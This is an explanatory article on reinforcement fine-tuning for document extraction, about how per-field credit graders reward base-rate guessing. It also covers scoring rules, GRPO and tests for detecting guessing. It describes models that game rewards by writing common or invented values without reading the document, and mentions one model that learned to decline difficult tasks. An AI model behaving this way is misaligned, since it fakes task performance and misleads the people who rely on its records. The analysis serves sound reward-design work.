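# Base-rate guessing when models are fine-tuned on per-field credit for data extraction

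## Extraction records, graders and reinforcement fine-tuning

Data extraction turns a document, such as an invoice, a contract or a laboratory report, into a structured record with a fixed set of fields. A large language model can often do this from written instructions alone, but a developer who wants better results can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on examples of the task. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the developer supplies a grader, which is a program or a second model that scores each output with a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Extraction graders commonly give credit for each correct field, and the reward for the whole record is the average credit across its fields.

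In most collections of documents, some fields have the same value nearly every time, so a model trained on per-field credit can earn the credit for those fields without using the document. Base-rate guessing is the practice of giving a field's common value because it is common, whatever the document says. A value's base rate is the share of documents in which it is correct. Per-field credit can also favour vague or multiple answers on hard fields, and a model that does well on the easy fields and badly on the rest.

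### Schemas, records and gold values

A schema lists the fields of a record and the kind of value each may hold. Developers usually write schemas and records in JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value. The running example in OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* is a model that answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Its schema requires two text fields, `compliant` and `explanation`, and allows no others. The `compliant` field should hold "yes", "no" or "needs review".

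A schema controls only the form of a record, so "Yes" is a valid entry under `compliant` whatever the policy contains. A required field also forces the model to give an answer even when the document doesn't contain one, unless the schema permits null, which means "the document does not state this".

The gold value is the reference answer for a field. Each row of OpenAI's training file contains a question and the gold values for both fields, which are stored outside the conversation in separate entries available only to the grader. In a post on the fine-tuning service in its Foundry platform, Microsoft (2026) contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate the correct answer, given as the last message of the conversation. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model therefore outputs a currency for an invoice and receives a score, but is never shown the correct currency.

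OpenAI gives six sample rows for the security example, three for training and three for testing, and cautions that they are only illustrations. The gold value of `compliant` is "yes" in four of the six, so a model that always wrote "yes" would get that field right in two thirds of these rows.

### An invoice example

In this invented example, a company extracts five fields from its suppliers' invoices. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy. "Net 30" means payment is due within 30 days, and a purchase order number is the buyer's reference for the order.

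| Field | Most common value | Base rate | Gold value on one sample invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | USD | 85% | EUR |
| Payment terms | net 30 | 70% | net 30 |
| Tax exempt | false | 90% | false |
| Purchase order number | null | 55% | PO-48213 |
| Invoice total | none (no value repeats) | – | 12480.00 |

Null is the most common gold value for the purchase order number because more than half of these invoices do not include one. On those invoices, null is correct and earns credit like any other correct answer.

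The sample invoice comes from a supplier that bills in euros and quotes an order number. Suppose that the model returns USD, net 30, false, null and 12480.00. The total is correct, and each of the other values is the most common one for its field. Three of the five fields match, so a grader that averages over fields gives 0.6. A model that tried to read the currency and misread it could have returned the same record and received the same score. Filling in the four common values without reading any invoice would get three of the five fields right on average.

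### A grader for two fields

OpenAI's *Graders*, the reference page for its scoring tools, includes a complete grader for a record with only two fields, a person's name and an email address. A text-similarity check scores the name from 0 to 1, according to how closely its characters match the gold value. A string check scores the email address 1 if it is identical to the gold value, capitals included, and 0 otherwise. A "multigrader", an object that combines the results of other graders, then takes the average:

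reward = (name + email) / 2

If the gold name is "John Doe" and the model writes "Jon Doe", the similarity is about 0.93 on RapidFuzz, the string-matching library that OpenAI uses for this check. The record then earns about 0.97 if the email address is right. A record with the right name and the wrong address earns 0.5. Any error in the address, even one mistyped letter, lowers the record's score by exactly 0.5, whatever the name scored. Records with the wrong address therefore score between 0 and 0.5, and records with the right one score between 0.5 and 1.

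According to OpenAI, the two checks differ because the address has to be exactly right, while some misspelling of the name is tolerable. Averaging the two scores only partly achieves this, because a record with a wrong address can still earn up to half the full reward, and an invented address scores no lower than an empty one.

Developers can choose whether to average scores. A multigrader's formula can also multiply them or take the smallest, and if the formula were name × email, any wrong email address would bring the reward to 0. But developers will mostly find averages in the documentation. OpenAI gives the two fields in its security example a weight of 0.5 each. The multigrader example in Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* averages a similarity score for a summary with an exact check on a label. Seekr's training platform, SeekrFlow, weights all graders equally unless the developer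 sets other weights.

### The training loop

OpenAI says that during training the service goes through the data set, samples several answers for each prompt, scores them all with the grader and applies a policy-gradient update. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model's rule for choosing outputs. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the model's weights to make a particular output more or less probable.

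Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used version of this loop, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For one document, the model produces a group of G outputs, and the grader gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of output i is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

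The update raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that output if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the push. GRPO also caps how far a single update can move these probabilities and penalizes drift from the original model, but the reward enters the calculation through the advantage.

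Another constructed example has four outputs for the sample invoice. The first has all five fields right and scores 1.0. The second has null for the purchase order number and scores 0.8. The third and fourth have the same null and also the wrong currency, USD, so they score 0.6 each. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.166, so the advantages are roughly +1.5, +0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. Training raises the probability of the whole second output, including its wrong null, because it scored above the group average.

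If all four outputs had earned the same reward, none would have differed from the average and the group would have contributed nothing to the update. Training therefore needs rewards that vary within a group. OpenAI tells developers not to expect gains from reinforcement fine-tuning if the model already scores at the minimum or maximum, and Microsoft warns that rewards that are too sparse or too uniform give a weak learning signal.

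Per-field credit is useful in practice because averaging over fields gives a record with four correct values a higher score than a record with two. All-or-nothing scoring gives 1 only if every field is right, so if a model rarely gets a long record perfect, almost all the scores in its groups would be zero. OpenAI also recommends, as general advice, a score that rises smoothly as answers improve rather than a pass-or-fail result.

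### Where extraction fits the providers' advice

Microsoft says reinforcement fine-tuning is especially effective for tasks such as structured data extraction, where correctness is unambiguous and a deterministic program can do the scoring. That is true of most invoice fields, such as a currency code, which either matches the gold value or does not.

OpenAI also says the task should be "guess-proof", because if a lucky guess can earn a higher reward, the model can be right through incorrect reasoning and the training signal becomes too noisy. It suggests splitting classes into subclasses or turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. But a field can have an unambiguous answer and still be easy to guess. In the invoice record, the total is already open-ended, but the tax-exempt field has only two possible values, one of which is right on 90% of invoices. Splitting those values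 into finer classes would mean inventing distinctions that nobody downstream needs. OpenAI also warns against skewed data, in which one label appears most of the time and so "invite[s] the model to guess that label", and recommends balancing the data set or giving rare cases more weight. Balancing a single skewed label is fairly easy, but a record has many fields, each with its own skew, and choosing invoices to even out the currencies may leave the payment terms as skewed as before.

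The size of the data set also matters, because always answering "USD" or "false" loses reward only on the few documents where that answer is wrong. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, and Microsoft suggests 10 to 100. At the base rates above, a set of 100 invoices would include about 15 in a currency other than dollars and about 10 that are tax exempt. A set of 20 would include about three and two.

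Microsoft's service reports the average reward on the training data and on a separate validation set. Microsoft treats a significant divergence between the two as a sign of possible reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task. This check probably misses base-rate guessing, because a validation set drawn from the same invoices has the same common values, so a model that guesses them does equally well on both sets.

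### Who offers such training

As of December 2026, OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, the best-known hosted service. On 7 May 2026 it barred organizations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform from starting. On 2 July it extended the ban to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. By 18 November it listed the creation of fine-tuning jobs as having "Restricted access", so both restrictions are in force. On 6 January 2027 the remaining active customers will lose the ability to create new jobs.

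Reinforcement fine-tuning has probably ended sooner. OpenAI supported the method on only one model, o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's schedule of retirements, listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. By 18 November o4-mini no longer appeared among the models awaiting shutdown, which is consistent with a shutdown on schedule but doesn't confirm it. If OpenAI kept to that date, its remaining customers can still create other kinds of fine-tuning job until January but have no model left for this one. The name-and-email grader and the advice around it remain useful as a record of how a major provider told developers to score extraction.

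Microsoft offers a similar service in Foundry, with the same kinds of grader and the same multigrader formula. In June 2026 it covered o4-mini, which any customer could tune, and GPT-5, which Microsoft had added the month before and offered by invitation only. Microsoft also planned to retire o4-mini. Its June schedule would retire the base model on 16 October 2026, let existing customers go on training it until at least 16 April 2027, and keep their tuned models running until 16 October 2027. If Microsoft has held to those dates, a new customer in December 2026 can get reinforcement fine-tuning there only with an invitation for GPT-5, whose base version is due to retire on 6 February 2027. Foundry also tunes some models whose weights are public, including Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b, but as of May 2026 Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed only supervised training for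 them.

SeekrFlow is one of the smaller hosted alternatives, and in August 2026 Seekr documented GRPO as its method. Developers supply a reference answer for each row and build the reward from string checks, text-similarity scores and a language-model judge, with weights that must add up to 1. By default, a tenth of the reward is for putting the reasoning and the answer inside separate tags, and an output in that format gets it even if the answer is wrong.

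A team with its own hardware can do all of this without a hosted service. Hugging Face's open-source library TRL includes a GRPO trainer that accepts reward functions written in Python, so the team can train an open-weight model on the invoice grader in a few lines of code. The team then chooses everything that the hosted services set by default, including the number of outputs in a group and the penalty for a wrong value.

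## Ways to score a record and when each one rewards a guess

The grader for a name and an email address scores an invented address no lower than a blank one, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Other scoring rules penalize wrong values, and the size of the penalty determines how sure a model must be before a guess raises its expected score.

A model's confidence in a value, written p, is the chance, given the document, that the value is correct. The break-even confidence is the level of p above which giving the value scores higher on average than answering null. If it is 0, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than null. If it is 0.4, a guess does so only when it is right more than 40% of the time. A model that has not read the invoice can still have high confidence, because p is then the base rate, which is 0.85 for "USD" in the invoice example.

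### Six scoring rules

Makhoul, Kubala and colleagues (2000), in *Performance Measures For Information Extraction*, compare a model's record with the gold record and count four outcomes:

- C, correct: the model gives the gold value.
- S, substitution: the field has a gold value and the model gives a different one.
- D, deletion: the field has a gold value and the model gives null.
- I, insertion: the gold value is null and the model gives a value.

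The gold record therefore holds N = C + S + D values, and the model's record holds M = C + S + I. In the table below, B is the number of fields that are null in both records, K is the number of fields in the schema, and q is the chance that the gold value is null.

| Rule | Score | A value earns more than null when |
|---|---|---|
| Average field accuracy | (C + B) / K | p > q |
| All-or-nothing scoring | 1 if S, D and I are all 0, otherwise 0 | p > q, if the fields are independent |
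| Recall | C / N | p > 0 |
| Precision | C / M | p > precision on the fields already filled |
| F1 | 2C / (N + M) | p > F1 / 2 |
| Slot error rate (lower is better) | (S + D + I) / N | p > q |

The sample invoice shows how the rules differ. Suppose the model gets the other four fields right and is unsure only about the purchase order number. The invoice may or may not include one, and the model may answer null or make up a wrong number.

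| Rule | Number printed, model gives null | Number printed, model gives a wrong one | No number printed, model gives null | No number printed, model invents one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average field accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| All-or-nothing scoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Slot error rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |

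When an invoice includes an order number, only precision and F1 give a wrong number a lower score than a null. When it doesn't, every rule except recall gives an invented number a lower score than a null.

### Field accuracy, slot error rate and all-or-nothing scoring

Under average field accuracy, a value scores better on average than null when its chance of being correct, p, is greater than the chance that null is correct, q. If every invoice states a currency, q is 0 for that field, so guessing a currency scores better on average than null, however unsure the model is. For the order number, null is correct on 55% of invoices, and a model that has not read the invoice has almost no chance of guessing the number, so its best answer is null. That null is also a base-rate guess, because the model gives it for being common, without having checked the invoice for a number.

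Slot error rate leads to the same choice. A value is wrong with probability 1 − p and null is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the value is better when p > q. For a single document, S + D + I is the number of wrong fields. Slot error rate divides that number by N, and field accuracy is based on the same count, so the two rules rank the possible records for a document in the same order.

All-or-nothing scoring gives credit for a field only if the rest of the record is also right, which happens with probability r. If the fields are independent, a value scores r × p on average and null scores r × q, so the break-even point is again p = q. All-or-nothing scoring therefore does not make null safer than a guess, but it does change how much guessing can score. Writing the most common value in every field always scores zero on the example invoices, because no total repeats and the record always has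 at least one error. The same record scores 0.60 on average under average field accuracy. But a model that reads only the total and fills in the most common values for the other four fields gets a perfect record on about 29% of invoices, if the fields vary independently (0.85 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.55).

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the N gold values that the model finds. A guess with probability p of being right adds p/N to recall on average and can never lower it, so the break-even confidence is 0. Even with a 99% chance that null is right and a 0.1% chance that the guess is right, guessing gives higher recall on average. Training on recall alone therefore never rewards a null answer.

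Precision has the opposite weakness. Suppose the model has filled M fields and got C of them right. Adding a value with probability p of being correct raises expected precision if (C + p) / (M + 1) is greater than C / M, which simplifies to p > C / M. The model should therefore fill a field only if that value is more likely to be right than its average answer so far. Expected precision is highest when the model fills only the field it is surest of, so a grader that used precision alone would teach it to return nearly empty records.

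### F1

F1 combines the two measures, and its break-even confidence takes one step to derive. Let T stand for N + M, the number of filled fields in the gold record plus the number in the model's record. One more value adds 1 to T and adds 2p to the numerator on average. The new score is higher when

(2C + 2p) / (T + 1) > 2C / T

Multiplying out gives p > C / T, and C / T is half of F1. At an F1 of 0.80, the break-even confidence is 0.40. In the table above, a model that leaves a printed order number null has an F1 of 8/9. A guess raises that to 1 if it is right and lowers it to 0.8 if it is wrong. Guessing and leaving the field null have the same expected F1 at p ≈ 0.44, half of 8/9.

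The derivation treats N as known. If the document might not state the field, N is also uncertain, and the threshold for a short record rises slightly. For example, a 30% chance that the invoice has no order number raises the threshold from 0.44 to 0.48.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, reached the same rule for yes-or-no labels. They write F1 as 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn), where tp counts true positives, fp false positives and fn false negatives. The denominator equals the number of predicted positives plus actual positives, so this is the formula above in other symbols. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the best policy is to mark a label as present when its probability is at least half of the best F1 the classifier can reach. Since F1 is at most 1, the threshold is at most 0.5.

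The threshold rises with the model's performance. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a label with a probability of 0.1, which should be predicted present if it is the most probable label in its batch. In a large batch where every other label has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the same label should be predicted absent. In extraction, F1 therefore rewards guessing most where the model is weakest. A model with an F1 of 0.30 gains from any guess with a probability above 0.15 of being correct, and if a grader computes F1 for each record separately, the threshold is lower on hard documents than on easy ones.

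In the extreme case, the classifier knows nothing about the individual document and gives every document the base rate as its probability. Lipton and colleagues prove that it then maximizes expected F1 by marking every document positive, however rare the positives are. If 20% of contracts contain some clause, a model that never reads them scores an F1 of about 0.33 by always answering that the clause is present, and 0 by always answering that it is absent. In Lipton and colleagues' case study, biomedical articles are to be tagged with 26,853 subject terms. If the features that predict the rare terms are lost, the best policy for F1 averaged over terms is to predict those terms frequently, which they call far from desirable.

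Makhoul and colleagues objected that F1 counts a deletion or an insertion half as much as a substitution, because 1 − F1 equals (S + (D + I) / 2) / ((N + M) / 2). They saw no reason to discount deletions and insertions and proposed slot error rate, which counts all three errors equally, as a better measure of how much errors burden the user. For the best system on the hardest of three tasks at MUC-6, a 1990s evaluation of extraction systems, 1 − F1 was 43.6% and the slot error rate was 61.2%.

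However, F1's discount on deletions helps discourage guesses. If the document states a field, a null is a deletion and a wrong value is a substitution, so F1 penalizes the null half as much. Slot error rate penalizes the two equally, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Whether equal penalties suit the user depends on how people use the records. Correcting either error may take the same effort, but a clerk can see an empty field at a glance and has to compare a wrong value with the invoice to notice it. On fields that the document leaves out, slot error rate can be the stricter measure. Makhoul and colleagues compare a system that returns nothing with one that returns only invented values, a fifth as many as there are values in the gold record. Slot error rate is 100% for the empty output and 120% for the invented one, while F1 is 0 for both.

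### The best record field by field and the likeliest record

Average field accuracy and all-or-nothing scoring have the same break-even rule when the fields are independent, but they can reward different records when the fields depend on each other. Suppose a scan is so blurred that the model can only narrow the invoice down to four suppliers, each with a different combination of currency and payment terms. The probabilities are 0.25 for euros with net 60, 0.25 for euros with net 14, 0.30 for pounds with net 30 and 0.20 for Swiss francs with net 30.

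The most likely currency is euros and the most likely payment term is net 30, each with a probability of 0.50. The table gives the average score of each record the model might return.

| Record | Average field accuracy | All-or-nothing scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Euros, net 30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pounds, net 30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Euros, net 60 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Euros, net 14 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Swiss francs, net 30 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

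Per-field credit is highest for euros with net 30, even though no supplier bills that way and the record must therefore contain an error. All-or-nothing scoring instead favors pounds with net 30, the most likely complete record. A model that learns to maximize per-field credit will therefore sometimes combine values that never occur together.

Statisticians know this result from multi-label classification, the task of choosing a set of labels for each item. Hamming loss is the share of labels that are wrong, and subset 0/1 loss counts the whole set as wrong if any label is. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) explains that the best prediction under Hamming loss needs only the separate probability of each label, even when the labels depend on one another. Under subset 0/1 loss, the best prediction is the most likely combination of labels, and the separate probabilities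 are enough only if the labels are independent given the item. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) shows that a predictor built for subset 0/1 loss can fall well short of the best achievable F-measure, the family of scores that includes F1.

The best record can differ between the two rules only when the document leaves real doubt. If one complete record is more than 50% likely to be correct, as with a clear scan, each of its values is too, so that record is best under both rules.

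### The case for partial credit

All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for impossible records or for getting only a few easy fields right, but it provides a weak training signal. A model that independently gets each field right 80% of the time produces a perfect record about 11% of the time with ten fields and about 1% of the time with twenty. If GRPO samples eight outputs per document, about 40% of the groups would contain no perfect record with ten fields, and about 91% with twenty. Those groups contribute nothing to training.

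*PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026), which describes a document-reading model with 0.9 billion parameters, says overly sparse pass-or-fail rewards made it hard for such a small model to benefit from reinforcement learning. Its reward multiplies a graded similarity score by a validity check that is either 0 or 1, so the model earns partial credit for content but nothing for an output that a program can't use. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* applies the company's general preference for smooth scores to extraction and suggests F1 on the extracted passages, fuzzy text matching or numeric accuracy checks. Average field accuracy is also smooth, but if the document always states a field, a wrong guess scores no worse than a blank. F1 is smooth too, but it penalizes wrong guesses more than blanks.

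*Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of two rewards for training models to write JSON that satisfies complicated schemas. One reward was pass or fail, and the other was the share of output tokens that were correct, even if the output was invalid. Before training, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters produced valid outputs 28.5% of the time on the paper's test. After training on 10,000 samples, it reached 31.2% with the pass-or-fail reward and 35.6% with the partial-credit reward. Pass-or-fail training reached 44.9% when the model also wrote comments about the structure as it generated the output. The results support partial credit, but they don't show that pass-or-fail rewards are ineffective.

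### What published extraction work rewards

Lu and colleagues' full method, which combined these changes, brought an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 79.7%, against 60.6% after supervised fine-tuning. But their main tasks contain no document and no gold record. The model receives a schema and has to invent content that fits it, apart from a few fields with prescribed formats or strings, so it can make up values without penalty. The results are evidence about learning a format, but they provide little evidence on whether partial credit teaches a model to read a document.

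In *MedRepBench*, Shang, Xia and colleagues (2025) at Baidu trained a model to extract five fields for each test on photographed Chinese laboratory reports, namely its name, value, unit, reference range and whether the result is abnormal. The reward was recall averaged over the five fields. They ran GRPO on 800 reports, starting from an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. Average recall from the image alone rose from 73.3% to 79.5%, slightly above the 78.6% of Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model.

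Recall alone would not penalize invented tests, so the benchmark cuts each output to the number of tests in the gold record. An invented test can then push a real one past the cutoff, though not always. If a report has 20 tests and the model finds 18, two invented tests at the end of the list displace nothing. Once the model has matched a test by name, a wrong value loses only the credit for that field, just as an empty one does. The abnormality flag is the easiest field to guess because it has few possible answers. If most results are normal, a model could get much of that field's credit without comparing any value with its reference range. The six-point gain is an average over all five fields, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better reading.

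Godoy (2025), in *Extract-0*, replaced exact matching with similarity. The model has 7 billion parameters and trained on about 280,000 synthetic examples drawn from academic papers, medical literature, Wikipedia and documents of the US Food and Drug Administration. For each field, the reward compares the model's value with the gold value according to its type:

- for text, the similarity of meaning, which a small language model measures;
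- for numbers, the relative difference;
- for dates, the distance in time.

The record's reward is the average of its field scores, or 0 if the output is not valid JSON or lacks a required field. Lists have their own matching formula.

On 1,000 held-out tasks, the average reward was 0.232 for the original model, 0.507 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.573 after GRPO. (Godoy's table of results gives 0.577 for the last figure.) GPT-4.1 scored 0.457, though it had not trained on this reward. Most of the gain from GRPO probably came from formatting, because invalid JSON scores 0 and the share of valid outputs rose from 79.9% to 89.0%. The average reward among valid outputs barely changed, from about 0.63 before GRPO to 0.64 after it. The newly valid outputs may come from harder documents, which would hide some improvement in the content.

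Extract-0 penalizes an invented value even less than exact matching does. A wrong company name earns some credit because it is similar in meaning to the right one, and a wrong date earns most of the credit if it is close to the true date. Leaving out a required field loses the reward for the whole record. A model that can't find a value therefore scores best by writing a plausible one.

Some teams use F1 as the reward, which penalizes invented values. *Beyond path selection* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2025) uses an F1 reward as the baseline for extracting entities and relations from scientific papers. Its own method adds further terms, including one that checks whether the passage the model cites as evidence occurs in the source text. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026) describes an F1 reward for turning charts into JSON, computed over the entries whose values match. Under both rewards, every extra entry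 enlarges the denominator, so a wrong one lowers the score.

Explicit penalties for invented values are less common. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a GRPO reward for receipts, whose fields are often legitimately empty, such as the departure point on a restaurant bill. The reward treats four cases separately: both records hold a value, both are empty, the model invents a value, or the model omits one. It penalizes invention and gives credit for correctly leaving a field empty. But when both records hold a value, the field earns a similarity score between 0 and 1, so a wrong guess on a field that the receipt states can never score below 0.

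## What base-rate guessing is and how to test for it

When a document states a field, many published extraction rewards score a wrong value no lower than a blank, so a model can guess without risk. Without reading the document, it is most likely to be right if it guesses the field's most common value.

A base-rate guesser gives the most common value for a field whatever the document says, so the term describes how a model behaves across documents. If a model writes USD for an invoice in dollars, the record is correct, but that one record doesn't show whether the model read the currency or writes USD every time.

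### The constant record

In the extreme case, the model does this for every field and returns the same record for every document. On the example invoices, that constant record is USD, net 30, false, null and an arbitrary total. Its expected reward under average field accuracy is the average of the base rates:

(0.85 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.55 + 0) / 5 = 0.60

This figure holds whether or not the fields depend on one another. The reward varies between invoices, from 0.80 when all four common values are right to 0.40 on the sample invoice, which is in euros and includes an order number.

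The constant record scores 0 under all-or-nothing scoring only because the total never repeats. If the company dropped the total from its schema, the same record would average 0.75 under field accuracy and get every field right on about 29% of invoices.

### Similar behaviours

Base-rate guessing is easy to confuse with a best guess on an unclear document, an invented value, or a reasonable inference from background knowledge. The table shows what each would produce for the currency field on three invoices. The last row shows the output of a model that reports only what the invoice states.

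| Behaviour | Invoice states EUR | No currency, supplier in Ohio | No currency, supplier in Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate guessing | USD | USD | USD |
| Best guess when the document is unclear | EUR | USD | USD |
| Invented, uncommon value | EUR | CHF | CHF |
| Background knowledge | EUR | USD | EUR |
| Stated values only | EUR | null | null |

On the Ohio invoice, three of the five models write USD, and nothing in the record shows why. All three are wrong if the gold value is null, but right if the person who prepared the gold values inferred dollars from the address.

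The invoice that states EUR separates base-rate guessing from the other behaviours, because it is the only one of them that leads a model to write USD there. A model that makes a best guess also writes the common value, and for the same reason, but only when it can't find a currency. A single error is weak evidence of guessing, because a model that misreads EUR could write USD too.

Invented values differ in how often they earn credit. A made-up order number almost never matches the gold value, so training with an exact-match grader rarely reinforces it. But a model that answers "USD" without reading the currency earns credit on 85% of invoices.

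The two invoices without a currency show whether the model uses background knowledge, because if it does, its answer changes with the supplier's address. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, similarly distinguish knowledge about the world, which can be a legitimate part of understanding language, from statistical irregularities learned from one data set. Suppliers in Ohio usually bill in dollars on most companies' invoices, whereas the 85% share of dollar invoices is specific to this company's suppliers. Some developers will still not want the model to infer the currency from the address, because they need the record to contain only what the invoice states.

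### Why a reward maximizer would guess

The argument that a model trained to maximize reward will guess common values has three premises:

- No answer earns negative credit.
- An unfilled field earns nothing.
- Reading the document is costly, or the model has not yet learned to do it reliably.

If the first two are true, filling a field never scores lower than leaving it blank and sometimes scores higher, so the model should fill every field. If the third is also true, the model scores higher by giving the most common value than by giving the value it would get by reading.

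A developer's blog post, *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), contains a simple grader that meets the first two premises. The task is to extract fields such as the date and province from press releases about military operations in Afghanistan. The code divides the number of fields that match the gold record by the total number of fields, so missing and wrong values both add nothing to the score. The post suggests penalizing false values more heavily if inventing a value is worse than missing one.

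The third premise depends on how the field's base rate, b, compares with the model's accuracy when it reads, a, minus the penalty for reading, c, in units of reward. Guessing is better when b > a − c. For the currency field, b is 0.85, so a model that reads currencies with 80% accuracy earns more by always writing USD than by writing what it reads, even if c is zero. At 98% accuracy, reading earns 0.13 more per invoice on that field, or 0.026 on the reward for the whole record. A small penalty could cancel that gain, for instance if the grader also deducts points for long reasoning.

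If wrong answers lose credit, guessing common values may still raise the score. With a penalty of 1, a guess that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.5. The model should then stop inventing order numbers, but always writing USD, which is right 85% of the time, still earns 0.70 on average for the currency field.

If an unfilled field earns some credit, the second premise fails, and a guess is worthwhile only when its chance of being right exceeds that credit. The model may then leave hard fields blank when it could have learned to read them. The *Reward design* post cites a related case from the e-commerce company Shopify, whose model learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks.

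If the model can read reliably without extra effort, the third premise fails and so does the argument for base-rate guessing. Guessing then helps only where the document leaves the value unclear, which is the best-guess behaviour in the table. The third premise is probably the weakest for a capable model and a clean invoice, since such a model can usually find a printed currency code before any fine-tuning. It is more plausible for small models, poor scans and values that the model has to work out from several parts of a long document.

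Training also reinforces only what the model produces. OpenAI warns that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot improve a model with a 0% success rate at a task. If no sampled output for a euro invoice contains EUR, the currency field's score cannot favour reading over guessing. The average score can hide this, because a model that returns the constant record scores 0.60, far from the minimum and maximum scores, which give training no signal.

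OpenAI's advice for making tasks "guess-proof" includes adding classes and using open-ended answers, which lower the chance that a guess is right. OpenAI also suggests changing the format "so guessing is costly", which removes the argument's first premise. A field's base rate is a simple measure of how far the field is from guess-proof.

### Comparing a model with the constant record

The simplest test is to combine the most common value of each field in the training documents into one record, submit that record for every test document, and score it with the same grader. This takes no model runs. Developers should compare the model's scores with the constant record's field by field, because a model can have a high total score and still do no better than the constant record on a field such as currency.

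A model can still beat the constant record without reading the values. It might recognize a supplier's logo and fill in the currency and terms that supplier used in the training data. Its answers then depend on the document but not on the values stated for those fields.

Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks*, looked for this kind of overlap in SROIE, a set of 1,000 scanned receipts from which models extract the business name, address, date and total. Receipts from the same business share a layout, name and address, and about 75% of the official test receipts used a template that also appeared in the training set. The researchers re-split the receipts so that no business appeared in both the training and test sets, then retrained 14 models. Average F1 fell from 94.3 to 85.6. Models that used only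 the text lost 10.5 points on average, and models that also used the layout or image lost 7.5.

The drop reflects both recall and the difficulty of reading receipts in unfamiliar layouts. Still, it shows that a random split can overstate how well a model will do on new suppliers. With invoices, a developer can put all of a supplier's invoices in either the training set or the test set, or build a stronger baseline that predicts each supplier's most common values.

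### Accuracy on uncommon values

Scoring the dollar invoices and the others separately reveals more than overall accuracy on the currency field. A model that always writes USD gets 100% on the dollar invoices and 0% on the rest. Averaging the accuracies for each currency also exposes the guessing. If the invoices use four currencies, a model that always writes USD averages 25%, compared with 85% overall accuracy.

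*Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* (2020) applied this test to visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Its benchmark, GQA-OOD, reports accuracy on frequent and rare answers separately. Accuracy fell as the answers became rarer, to about 30 points below the overall figure. The paper counts a correct answer as a sign of reasoning only if the answer is rare both in the data and in the model's own output. By that standard, a correct "CHF" is much better evidence that the model read the document than a correct "USD" is.

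Low accuracy on rare values could also mean that they are harder. *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (2017) tried to tell the two explanations apart by training a model called MCB twice, once on a full data set and once only on questions whose answers appeared fewer than 1,000 times. The version trained only on rare answers did better on rare-answer questions of every type. The paper concludes that MCB could learn rare answers but favoured common ones to maximize overall accuracy. However, the version trained only on rare answers also had fewer answers to choose from, which may explain part of its advantage.

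The test needs enough uncommon cases. If a model gets 13 of 15 non-dollar invoices right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 96%.

### Removing the document

Language researchers have long tested data sets by training models on inputs with an essential part missing. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences and decides whether the second, called the hypothesis, follows from the first. Poliak and colleagues trained a model on only the hypotheses from each of ten data sets. On SNLI, the largest, the model was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. It beat the most common label on six of the ten sets. On the other four, without the first sentence, it learned to give the most common label every time.

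In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) instead removed the question and gave models only the passage. These models exceeded 50% accuracy on 14 of the 20 reading tasks in bAbI and sometimes matched models given both. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, without seeing any X-rays, it outperformed the leading image-reading models and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average.

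If the instructions and schema are the same for every invoice, a model trained without the invoices can't tell one case from another. The best it can do is output the constant record, and the developer can calculate that record's score without training a model. If the prompt also includes a file name or the sender's address, a model could learn something about the missing invoice from it and might do better than the constant record.

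These experiments tell us more about the data than about the model. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a model trained on partial input is a different model from one trained on the full input. Its success shows that the data contains a shortcut, which the full-input model may or may not use.

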